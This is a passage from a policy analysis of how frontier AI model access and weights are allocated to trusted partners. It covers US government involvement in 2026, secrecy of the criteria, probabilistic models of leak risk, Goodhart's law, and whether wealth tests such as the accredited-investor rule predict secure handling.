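Only the last row deals directly with secure handling, and only some of its controls apply to weights. Background checks, managed devices and limits on outgoing traffic would help protect a file. Short-lived API keys would not protect a copy on the recipient's own disk, because they secure a connection to someone else's server. Anthropic's tiers also don't specify which attackers their controls should stop, unlike the security levels drawn up by the research organisation RAND.

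### How the US government became involved

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would select together. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

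The order left the selection of partners almost entirely open. Just Security noted that the order doesn't define "trusted partner", set the length of the partners' early access, or explain when and on what terms anyone else could use the model.

The government soon imposed a much blunter rule based on nationality. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic shut down both models for everyone because, according to Techzine, it had no reliable way to tell American users from others.

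The order did not give details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but the company had seen this method reveal only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed research on Fable and agreed that it posed no risks that other public models didn't, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* in the Los Angeles Times.

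Even if the danger was real, nationality was a poor way to sort users. Like location in the AI Diffusion Rule, it does not indicate how careful someone is, and the order treated citizens of close allies the same as citizens of rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Read literally, the order would have barred the institute's British staff from continuing that work.

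Two weeks later the government switched to a list of approved organisations. More than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them members of Glasswing, could use Mythos 5 again, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that approved companies no longer needed an export licence for employees who weren't US citizens. Organisations not on the list still faced the restrictions. The test had changed from nationality to employer, so a foreign engineer at an approved company could now use the model.

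On the same day, 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It described the first users as "trusted partners" whose participation it had shared with the government (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). The Associated Press reported that there were about 20 of them and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI didn't name them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Anthropic has since announced that the export controls on Mythos 5 have ended.

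Officials stayed involved in choosing users after these emergencies ended. CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. A repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reports that a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the same sources, Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval for their partner lists through a programme called Gold Eagle.

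The Trump administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework left out open models. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar gap. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that membership of the trusted partner programme was highly sought after among US companies, though outsiders were unsure how the programme worked. It still had no established public criteria in October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with the government.

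### Why give defenders a head start?

The case for selecting users depends on the head start described earlier, and Glasswing produced some evidence for it. By early June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

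Starting with a few large software suppliers makes sense because one repair can protect everyone who uses the product. But Anthropic also reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, telling the people responsible and getting repairs installed. Much of that work falls to volunteers who maintain open-source software and to organisations that only run it. Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations after its June expansion, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced tools. A small, hand-picked group is therefore easiest to justify in the first weeks.

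### Should the criteria be secret?

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, said of the approved list, "No one knows how these companies are picked." An organisation that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether it was rejected for poor security, a missing document or a political reason, so it can't correct a mistake or prepare a better application.

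Developers and governments have good reasons to keep some information confidential. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments might learn which abilities worry American officials. A list of members would show attackers whose logins to steal. Details of how reviewers catch false identities would help people create better ones. Louise Marie Hurel criticizes the secrecy in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* but accepts that some parts of the process may have to be classified.

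These reasons apply to test questions, names and investigative methods, but they are much weaker for the general conditions of entry. Anthropic publishes its conditions in detail, and most would help honest applicants without making the process much easier to cheat. For example, a firm can't easily fake an accreditation that Anthropic can look up in a public registry.

Publishing the criteria would do even more good in a scheme for weights. Applicants preparing for an outside assessor to inspect them against a security standard would have to improve their security, whereas they could gain an impressive affiliation or write a good statement of purpose without becoming any safer.

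### Who should choose?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", partly because of the power this gives officials. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes how an administration could secretly approve one political party's access before an election and refuse the other's, or hold up one company's model while letting a competitor's through. No one has shown that either has happened, but secret criteria would make either hard to detect.

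The concern extends beyond the left. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access to frontier models* that the government could use its role in picking partners as a weapon. Anthropic's position shows why people worry. It needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve its customers while it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

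The White House responds that participation is voluntary and that it doesn't approve releases. That is hard to reconcile with the June export order, which Anthropic had to obey. A better defence is that governments know things companies don't, including which organisations foreign spies have penetrated. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model.

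Leaving the choice to developers creates a risk of favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models has become a competitive advantage among security companies. A developer that grants access can favour its customers and investors. Amazon, for example, was both a launch partner in Glasswing and Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. But Amazon is also an obvious choice on the merits because a large share of the internet runs on its servers, so favouritism is difficult to prove or rule out.

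It may be best to divide the decision about who receives weights. A developer knows what its model can do, and a government may know who is trying to steal it. Neither is an ideal judge of a particular recipient's security, because the developer may want to make a sale and the government may want to gain influence.

### Who is left out?

Critics also argue that these arrangements favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that big developers had previewed the government's framework but most open-source developers had not. A coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Among users, Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies, and the government's list included many of the Fortune 500. Glasswing's members then moved to Anthropic's top tier without new approval for current models, while newcomers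 face an in-depth review with no target date.

One argument for favoring large companies is that smaller ones depend on software they maintain. This is convincing for the maker of a major operating system, but less so for a large company that mainly uses other people's software, or for a security firm whose smaller rival does equally good work. Size is being used as a proxy for importance, and it isn't evidence that any of these companies would handle a model securely.

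Small defenders have somewhat better access than they did in April. The executive order asked officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital would not pass a test based on harm to 100 million people, but it could apply for Defense Access, as could an independent researcher. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Open-source projects can draw on the $35 million in credits announced in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

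The higher tiers remain closed to individuals, however skilled. This is a loss for some independent researchers, but a similar rule would be easier to defend for weights, because one person can't provide separation of duties or have a colleague review who has opened the file. Small laboratories are a harder case, since they could provide both but may lack the paperwork to prove it.

Foreign defenders have less secure access. Hurel observes that the June order showed allied users could lose a frontier model overnight. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American. Asked whether such controls undermined American alliances on AI, a State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American technological dominance. Officials were particularly worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

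That worry is a reason to screen for ties to hostile governments, but not to take access away from a British hospital's security team. Hurel expects excluding allies to push other countries towards their own models or Chinese open ones, and gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An organisation that switches to an open model escapes American vetting altogether. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

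### Proposals for published criteria and appeals

The most specific proposal comes from Mingyan Liu at the Federation of American Scientists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would consult security agencies and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners by their function. Separately, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would check the government's standards for testing models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

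Criteria based on function would be clearer than an unexplained list and fairer to small organisations that do important work. But they would mostly establish that an organisation needs access. A scheme for weights would also have to test how the organisation protects them, and the same research centres might be suitable inspectors.

Hurel would start with a minimum set of disclosures and develop formal standards later, because standards bodies work slowly. The first stage would include a shared vocabulary for kinds of access, what triggers a review and what a trusted designation requires. She also wants access to follow established security principles, such as giving people no more access than they need and setting an end date. End dates work well for hosted accounts but are hard to enforce for weights.

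Appeals have received less attention. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's programme can apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw access at their sole discretion. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when the government restricts a model, and Congress could also overturn the decision. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals.

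An appeal process for weights would need to treat wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals differently, because a developer can reverse a laboratory's rejection a few weeks later but cannot recover a stolen copy. The developer could reasonably withhold the weights until the appeal is over and offer hosted access in the meantime, much as Anthropic gives applicants for its higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it finishes the review.

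## When does a proxy tell you anything about trustworthiness?

Anyone who hands out weights has to guess how the recipient will treat them over several years. Employers make a similar guess when they hire. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer can't observe an applicant's future productivity and has to judge by observable facts such as education, previous work or a criminal record.

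Proxies like these take little time or effort to check. Google DeepMind can confirm from a web page that an AlphaFold 3 applicant's organisation exists, whereas inspecting the organisation's computers might take weeks. Proxies are also easy to defend. A reviewer who admits everyone with a certain certificate can show that all applicants faced the same rule, and can cite that rule if a recipient later loses the weights. A gatekeeper could go on using the certificate for years even if it doesn't predict secure handling, because it would still be quick to check and easy to defend.

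### Bayes' rule for applicants

A trait is evidence of trustworthiness only if it is more common among applicants who would handle the weights securely than among those who wouldn't, and it is strong evidence only if it is much more common. Nearly all laboratories have a website, whether they are careful or careless, so having one is almost no evidence of good security.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, makes this exact. The share of trait-holders who are insecure is the number of insecure applicants with the trait, divided by the number of all applicants with the trait. In symbols, T means having the trait, S means that an applicant would handle the weights securely, and I means that the applicant wouldn't:

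$$P(I \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(T \mid I)\,P(I) + P(T \mid S)\,P(S)}$$

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 90% would handle the weights securely. The developer requires a credential that 80% of the secure applicants and 50% of the insecure ones have. It admits 720 secure applicants and 50 insecure ones, so about 6.5% of its recipients are insecure. If it instead required an audit that 80% of the secure applicants and 10% of the insecure ones would pass, it would admit 720 secure applicants and 10 insecure ones, and about 1.4% of its recipients would be insecure.

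Secure applicants are equally likely to pass either test, so the audit works better only because fewer insecure applicants pass it. The odds that an applicant is secure start at 9 to 1. Passing the credential test multiplies them by 80/50, to about 14 to 1, and passing the audit multiplies them by 80/10, to 72 to 1. Each test turns away 180 secure applicants, though the developer could still offer them hosted access.

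If, within each group, passing one test had no bearing on passing the other, requiring both would leave about 0.9% of recipients insecure and turn away 324 careful applicants. Combining tests is promising in theory, but the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found no serious studies of it in security screening.

The result also depends on what share of applicants are secure. If only half were, 38% of those with the credential would be insecure, as would 11% of those who passed the audit. Nobody knows the real share among applicants for model weights.

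When wrongdoers are very rare among the people tested, most of those a test flags are innocent. The council's example involved 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a lie detector more accurate than real ones. With the detector set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. A more lenient setting would reduce the false alarms to 39 but miss 8 of the 10 spies.

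The same problem affects any attempt to find the rare applicant who plans to leak the weights. Carelessness is probably much more common. The National Research Council judged that far more employees let classified information slip than commit espionage. A developer may therefore find a test for poor security more useful than an equally accurate test for bad intentions.

Even a weak test can deter some people from trying to get in. But the council also warned that trusting a test too much can lead an organisation to relax its other defences. For example, a developer might skip an inspection because the laboratory's director has an impressive credential.

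### The chance of at least one loss

Even a small risk per recipient adds up. Let p be the chance that a recipient loses the weights in a given year. It keeps them with probability 1 − p. If the recipients' risks are independent, the chance that all n of them keep the weights is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one loss is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one loss}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

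If each recipient has a 1% chance of an incident each year, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 10% with 10 recipients and about 63% with 100. With 10 recipients who hold the weights for five years, it is about 39%. To keep the yearly chance at 10% with 100 recipients, a developer would need to reduce each recipient's yearly risk to about 0.1%.

The right measure is whether at least one copy leaks, because a single public leak can supply everyone. Hosting sites can remove the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere. After such a leak, the other recipients' security no longer keeps the model from the public. A thief who kept the weights private would do less damage to the scheme, since everyone else would still lack access.

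This also makes the worst recipient more important than the typical one. Suppose nine laboratories each have a 0.1% yearly risk of a loss and a tenth has a 20% risk. The chance of at least one loss that year is about 21%. Eliminating the risk at the nine good laboratories would only reduce it to 20%, while bringing the tenth up to their standard would reduce it to about 1%. A developer that approves a group of laboratories because they are good on average could easily overlook the one that creates most of the risk.

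The next table combines this with the applicant example. It assumes that a secure recipient has a 0.1% chance of losing the weights in a year, that an insecure one has a 10% chance, and that the developer picks 100 recipients at random from those who pass. These numbers are also invented.

| Entry test | Insecure share of those who pass | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | about 67% |
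| Credential | 6.5% | about 53% |
| Audit | 1.4% | about 21% |
| A perfect test | 0% | about 10% |

The credential helps, but a loss is still more likely than not. Even a perfect test leaves a 10% chance of a loss, because careful recipients sometimes fail too. The developer can then reduce the risk further by choosing fewer recipients.

The formula assumes that a loss by one recipient makes a loss by another neither more nor less likely. But real recipients use the same software and cloud providers and face the same attackers. If ten recipients stored the weights with one cloud company, and only a failure there could expose them, the chance of a loss would be 1% rather than 10%, but all ten copies would be exposed at once. Other connections increase the chance of a loss. Someone who broke into one laboratory's email could use it to trick the staff of another. A longer list of recipients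 may also attract attackers who would have ignored a short one, in which case each new recipient increases p for all the others.

### How applicants and attackers game a proxy

A proxy may be informative only until applicants know they are judged by it. To explain when a proxy stays informative, Spence distinguishes signals, which applicants can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. A signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money or effort to acquire it.

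In Spence's example, workers have a productivity of either 1 or 2, and all of them can buy education. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by reaching it. If y* is below 1, everyone reaches it, so the employer can't use education to tell the two groups apart.

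An audit can be evidence of trustworthiness because a laboratory that already controls access to its files needs to do less to pass. A short online course takes careful and careless applicants about the same effort, so it would do little to distinguish them. Even a demanding credential may be poor evidence if its demands are unrelated to security. For example, a doctorate in biology is probably no easier to earn for people who are good at protecting files.

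*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models applicants who can report their traits honestly with no effort, fake them with a little effort, or improve them with a lot. Applicants who improve get better at what the gatekeeper cares about, unlike the workers in Spence's example. A developer should therefore make faking harder, for instance by having an inspector look at the system instead of accepting a written policy.

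Economists and statisticians often discuss gaming under the name of Goodhart's law. A later paraphrase, which *Building less-flawed metrics* quotes, is that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divided the failures that the law covers into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four could affect a scheme for weights:

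- In regressional failure, the proxy and the goal differ, so choosing the top scorers partly selects for the difference. The laboratory with the best audit score may have been lucky in which machines the auditor examined.
- In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes. Having more security staff may help most organisations, but a huge one may also have too many people and systems to watch.
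- In causal failure, changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. If careful people tend to join a professional body, making everyone join won't make anyone careful.
- In adversarial failure, someone games the proxy on purpose, for example by setting up a company that exists only to qualify.

Website seals became a misleading proxy for trustworthiness. TRUSTe, a certification company, sold seals that sites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular sites against the results of automated tests for spam, unwanted software and other bad practices. About 94.6% of the certified sites were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of the uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal (0.38% against 0.17%), so the seal was a reason to trust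 a site less.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which untrustworthy sites are keener to get certified. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and earned its money from the sites it approved. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. But a certifier can reject some applicants and still approve a worse-than-average group if enough bad sites apply. A better objection is that the seal's rules didn't cover some of the behaviour the tests measured, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the tests.

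The quality of TRUSTe's members seems to have fallen over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, judging by later tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that good early members build a reputation that worse ones can exploit later. The same could happen to a weights scheme that starts with a few excellent laboratories and grows without strict checks. BBBOnLine's rival seal involved closer evaluation, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to prove that the closer evaluation worked, and it led to a backlog.

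Keeping criteria secret offers limited protection against gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) explains that applicants who don't know a rule try to learn it, and can often work it out from who gets accepted. *Strategic Classification* (2015) acknowledges that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accuracy. Needing secrecy would be a bad sign in a scheme for sharing weights, because the developer couldn't take back copies it had given out before the criteria became known.

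Evidence from before a criterion existed is harder to manipulate. Gambetta and Székely (2014), in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, had people play a game that measured generosity before they knew that a game involving trust would follow, so their early choices couldn't have been an attempt to look trustworthy in the second game. A developer could ask applicants for access logs and incident reports from before it announced its scheme, though it would need to check that nobody had edited them.

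Capable attackers can impersonate someone who has the trait instead of acquiring it themselves. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a contest between impostors and people trying to detect them, and finds that moderately accurate checks can keep impersonation rare even when the stakes are high. This is encouraging for identity checks, but the finding may apply less to a foreign intelligence service, which might lose little by failing and could try again under another name.

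Attackers can also target people and organisations that qualified honestly. They could steal an approved laboratory's weights or recruit one of its employees, and they could use the published criteria to choose their targets. An applicant may therefore pose much less risk before approval than afterwards, when it holds weights that attackers want.

### What evidence from other fields can show

Nobody appears to have published a dataset that links recipients of model weights to what happened to their copies. Lists of incidents are not a substitute. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, one of which mentions the possible compromise of model weights. But to test a proxy, researchers would also need to know which recipients kept their weights secure, and which of those had the trait used as the proxy.

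Employers in Spence's model eventually see how productive their workers are and can correct their beliefs, though Spence (1981) acknowledged in *Signaling, Screening, and Information* that this can take a while. A developer may never find out that a recipient lost the weights, or which recipient did. Identifying marks in each copy could help, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that making them survive changes to the model remains an open problem.

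A clean record is also weak evidence until it is long. Under the same independence assumption, a developer would need about 300 recipient-years without a loss (for example, 100 recipients for three years) to be 95% confident that the yearly risk per recipient is below 1%. The developer would also have to be sure of noticing every loss.

The best available evidence therefore comes from fields with longer records, but results from one setting can be badly misleading in another. The National Research Council calculated how the same lie detector would perform on two groups. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, someone who failed would have an 81% chance of being guilty. Among employees, with one offender per thousand, the chance would be 0.4%. The probability that an organisation with a given trait is secure is therefore riskier to borrow from another setting than an estimate of how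 much more common the trait is among secure organisations. Even the estimate of how common the trait is may change when the attackers do.

Lenders have good data on outcomes. They learn which borrowers stopped paying, so they can test whether income or credit history predicted it and see how borrowers try to game those proxies. Their records can't show whether a rich or reliable borrower would protect model weights. Lenders can also charge enough interest to cover some bad loans, but careful recipients of weights can't make up for one leak.

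Biosecurity is a closer comparison in some ways, because laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens also worry about trusted staff, and a single failure could do irreversible harm. Their experience can show how institutions vet people and what vetting misses. But serious failures are rare, so it is hard to measure how well any criterion predicts them. Stealing a pathogen also requires physical access and the skill to keep it alive, while someone can steal weights over a network.

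Data protection is probably the closest match, because personal records, like model weights, are files that people can copy unnoticed and nobody can take back. Breach reports let researchers compare organisations that have a certain trait with those that don't. But the reports omit breaches that nobody noticed, so an organisation with better monitoring may appear less secure. Many data thieves are ordinary criminals, so success against them is weak evidence that an organisation could stop a foreign state. The two biomedical databases that Özcan and colleagues cite as precedents show that an institution can vet users and impose security standards, but not that the vetting prevents leaks.

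A proxy's failures in these fields are more informative than its successes. If a trait doesn't predict which organisations lose records to ordinary criminals, there is little reason to expect it to predict which ones can keep weights from an intelligence service.

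## Does wealth predict secure handling?

None of the schemes and proposals described so far requires a recipient to have a minimum income or net worth, and nobody seems to have published a proposal for such a test. But money already affects who can use a large model's weights, and there is a case for counting wealth in an applicant's favour. A wealthy recipient can pay for better security, has more to lose if that security fails, and can pay damages to the victims if someone steals the weights and does harm with them.

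### Where money already matters

The hardware needed to run a large model is an unstated wealth test. Using prices from early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips to run DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model at the time, would cost at least $256,000. Running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision required at least $300,000 of chips. Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights took 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 of the same chips, which would cost roughly $1 million.

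These costs deter people who want to run or alter the model on their own machines, but not someone who only wants to sell or publish the file. Poorer applicants can rent hardware, but then they keep the weights on a cloud company's machines and depend on its security. This could be an improvement if the company is better at security than they are.

A developer can also create a wealth test by charging a high licence fee or accepting only large contracts. OpenAI's special access programme for life scientists applies a mild version by requiring institutions to have an existing service agreement. Paying a high fee shows that an applicant has money and wants the model badly, which is also true of a foreign intelligence service. A small laboratory might pay the fee with money it would otherwise spend on security. AlphaFold 3's non-commercial rule has the opposite effect, because it excludes large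 drug companies, which are among the richest potential applicants.

### The accredited investor rule

The closest precedent for an explicit wealth test comes from American financial regulation. A company that sells shares to the public normally has to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose a lot about itself. It can avoid this by selling privately, mainly to "accredited investors". Individuals qualify with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or with an income above $200,000 ($300,000 jointly with a spouse) in each of the past two years if they expect to earn as much this year. Some organisations qualify with more than $5 million in assets, according to National Law Review's *Rethinking the 'Qualified Client' Standard*.

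The SEC has given two main reasons why accredited investors don't need the protection of registration: they are financially sophisticated, and they can bear the loss of their investment. According to Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026), the rule defining these investors has relied largely on wealth as a proxy for sophistication since 1982. In *Statement On Amending The "Accredited Investor" Definition* (2020), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce accepted that wealth may show an ability to withstand losses but denied that it shows sophistication.

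The ability to bear a loss is the better argument for the rule, but it doesn't apply to weights. An investor who puts $50,000 into a bad private company mainly hurts their own household, so it makes sense to ask whether they can afford it. When a laboratory loses a model's weights, most of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and the laboratory's ability to survive its own losses doesn't help them. A wealth test for weights would therefore have to rely on wealth being a sign of competence, or on its effect on incentives.

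SEC staff have tested how closely wealth and financial knowledge are related. In *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership*, Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative survey of 6,392 Americans from January 2024, along with the same people's answers to earlier surveys. They compared 881 people who met the accredited investor criteria with 4,160 investors who did not.

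| Measure | Accredited investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about mutual funds answered correctly, out of 11 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Basic financial literacy, out of 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Numeracy, out of 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Used a professional for investment decisions | 45.3% | 19.0% |
| Had ever been persuaded to invest by a promise of high or guaranteed returns | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Aged 60 or over | 45.0% | 31.7% |

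The accredited investors knew more, but they still got nearly half of the mutual fund questions wrong. The gap between the groups was about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen accredited investor would outscore a randomly chosen other investor about 71% of the time. Wealth is a real but weak sign of knowledge, so a wealth test would admit many people who know little and exclude many who know a lot.

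Boyd (2026), in *Democratizing Private Markets*, goes further and calls wealth a flawed proxy, citing several peer-reviewed studies. One, by van Rooij, Lusardi and Alessie, found that financial literacy was a better predictor of share ownership than wealth, income or education. A review by Lusardi and Mitchell found that literacy varied widely within every income bracket. Boyd works for the brokerage Robinhood, which would probably gain customers if the rule were looser. The studies give a good reason to test knowledge directly, but they don't show that wealth is uninformative, and the SEC survey suggests that it is somewhat informative.

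The rule has also become much easier to satisfy. The share of American households that qualify rose from about 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022, mainly because the SEC never raised the thresholds to match inflation. If it had, only about 6.5% would have qualified in 2022, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Staff Report on Definition of Accredited Investor*. InvestmentNews' *Private securities investor threshold needs a rethink, warns advisor* reported that the SEC expects the share to reach about 30% by 2032. A fixed threshold for weights would weaken in the same way unless someone updated it. The hardware barrier also weakens whenever chips get cheaper or developers find ways to run models on fewer of them.

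In August 2020 the SEC began accrediting anyone who held one of three licences in good standing, regardless of wealth (SEC, 2020). The licences are Series 7 for general securities representatives, Series 65 for investment adviser representatives, and Series 82 for people who sell private securities. Judging by the survey by Carman and colleagues, only about 1% of Americans qualify through a licence alone.

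Two of the five SEC commissioners, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, voted against the change. Financial Planning's *SEC opens gates to accredited investor status — and draws rebuke* reported their objection that the agency couldn't say with confidence how many private offerings took place. National Law Review's *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor* reports that the SEC has since found no evidence that the change harmed investors. This is only mildly reassuring if the agency still knows little about private offerings. A developer that had heard of no losses among the recipients of its weights would be in a similar position.

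On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comments on accrediting certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners, holders of certain other financial licences, and people who pass a new exam. Anyone aged 18 or over could take the exam for about $100, and a pass would probably last ten years, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026). The SEC has not adopted any of these changes, and the wealth tests would remain if it did.

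Even people who want to test knowledge disagree about how to do it. The new exam would closely follow the Securities Industry Essentials exam, which covers basic knowledge of the industry. NASAA (2025), the association of state securities regulators, had already opposed using that exam to qualify ordinary investors and wanted a test of relevant knowledge combined with practical experience.

### Does wealth pay for security?

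A wealthy recipient can afford expensive security but may not buy it. Protecting the weights may require dedicated machines, staff who watch for intruders at all hours, and outside specialists who try to break in. In the SEC survey, accredited investors were more than twice as likely as other investors to use a professional for investment decisions, yet most of them didn't. Similarly, a company with billions in the bank can give its research laboratory a tiny security budget.

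A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would accredit investors who take personalised advice from a registered adviser or broker, whatever their wealth. Mondaq's *Broadening Access To Private Markets* describes the bill, which was still in committee that month. Accreditation would depend on whether investors use expert help rather than whether they could afford it. A developer could similarly ask what an applicant spends on protecting the weights and who does the work. This would be fairer than a wealth test to a small laboratory if a donor or government pays for its security.

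Many failures cost very little to prevent. Anthropic's contractor could have avoided exposing its folder by setting the permissions correctly, and money doesn't help if nobody checks them. Defending against a foreign intelligence service is much more expensive, and a poor applicant probably can't do it alone. Wealth therefore matters most for dangerous models that such attackers want. But the recipient only needs enough money to pay for the required controls, and any wealth beyond that is only weak evidence that it will handle the weights securely.

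Wealth can also bring security problems. A rich company usually has more employees, offices and software than a small laboratory, which gives attackers more ways in. Five staff who keep the weights on one offline machine have less to defend. A rich employer's staff can still have money troubles, which is one reason security clearance investigators look at people's debts.

### Are large companies breached less often?

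Breach records might seem a good way to test whether larger or richer organisations are more secure. But how often an organisation is breached depends on two things:

$$\text{breaches per year} = \text{attacks per year} \times \text{share of attacks that succeed}$$

Suppose a large company faces 1,000 serious attacks a year and 0.1% succeed, while a small one faces 20 and 1% succeed. The large company would expect one breach a year and the small one 0.2, so the large company would be breached five times as often even though each attack on it was ten times less likely to succeed. Someone who looked only at the number of breaches would wrongly choose the small company.

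The SEC survey has a similar problem. Accredited investors were more likely to say that someone had persuaded them to invest by promising high or guaranteed returns. They may be easier to fool than their test scores suggest, but fraudsters may also approach them more often because they have more money. They are also older, so they have had more years in which this could happen. Carman and colleagues add that some respondents may have been thinking of safe products, such as certificates of deposit.

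The share of attacks that succeed is the more useful number for choosing recipients, because even an obscure laboratory may attract attackers once it has the weights. But this share is hard to measure. Researchers would need to count failed attacks as well as successful ones, compare organisations facing similar attackers, and allow for differences in how many of their breaches organisations notice.

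The cost of past breaches is also a poor guide to secure handling. A company with more customers has more records to lose and more people to notify, so its breaches can cost more in total. The harm from leaked weights doesn't depend on the size of the organization that leaked them. The same breach can also hurt a small company much more relative to its income. A $2 million loss is 20% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, but 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion.

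### Do the rich have more to lose?

A recipient that would have to pay for a leak has a reason to prevent one, but it can't pay more than it has. Let c be the yearly cost of a security measure that cuts the chance of losing the weights from p₀ to p₁. Let H be the harm from a loss, W the recipient's wealth, and q the chance that someone traces the loss to the recipient and makes it pay. If money were the only consideration, the recipient would buy the measure when:

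$$c < q\,(p_0 - p_1)\,\min(W, H)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the measure costs $2 million a year, cuts the yearly risk from 5% to 1%, and guards against a harm of $1 billion. Even if every loss gets traced, a laboratory worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so the measure would save it an expected $0.8 million a year and it wouldn't buy it. A company worth $500 million would save an expected $20 million a year, so it would buy the measure. Economists call a party that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". The best argument for preferring wealthy recipients is that they have more to lose, which gives them more reason to pay for security.

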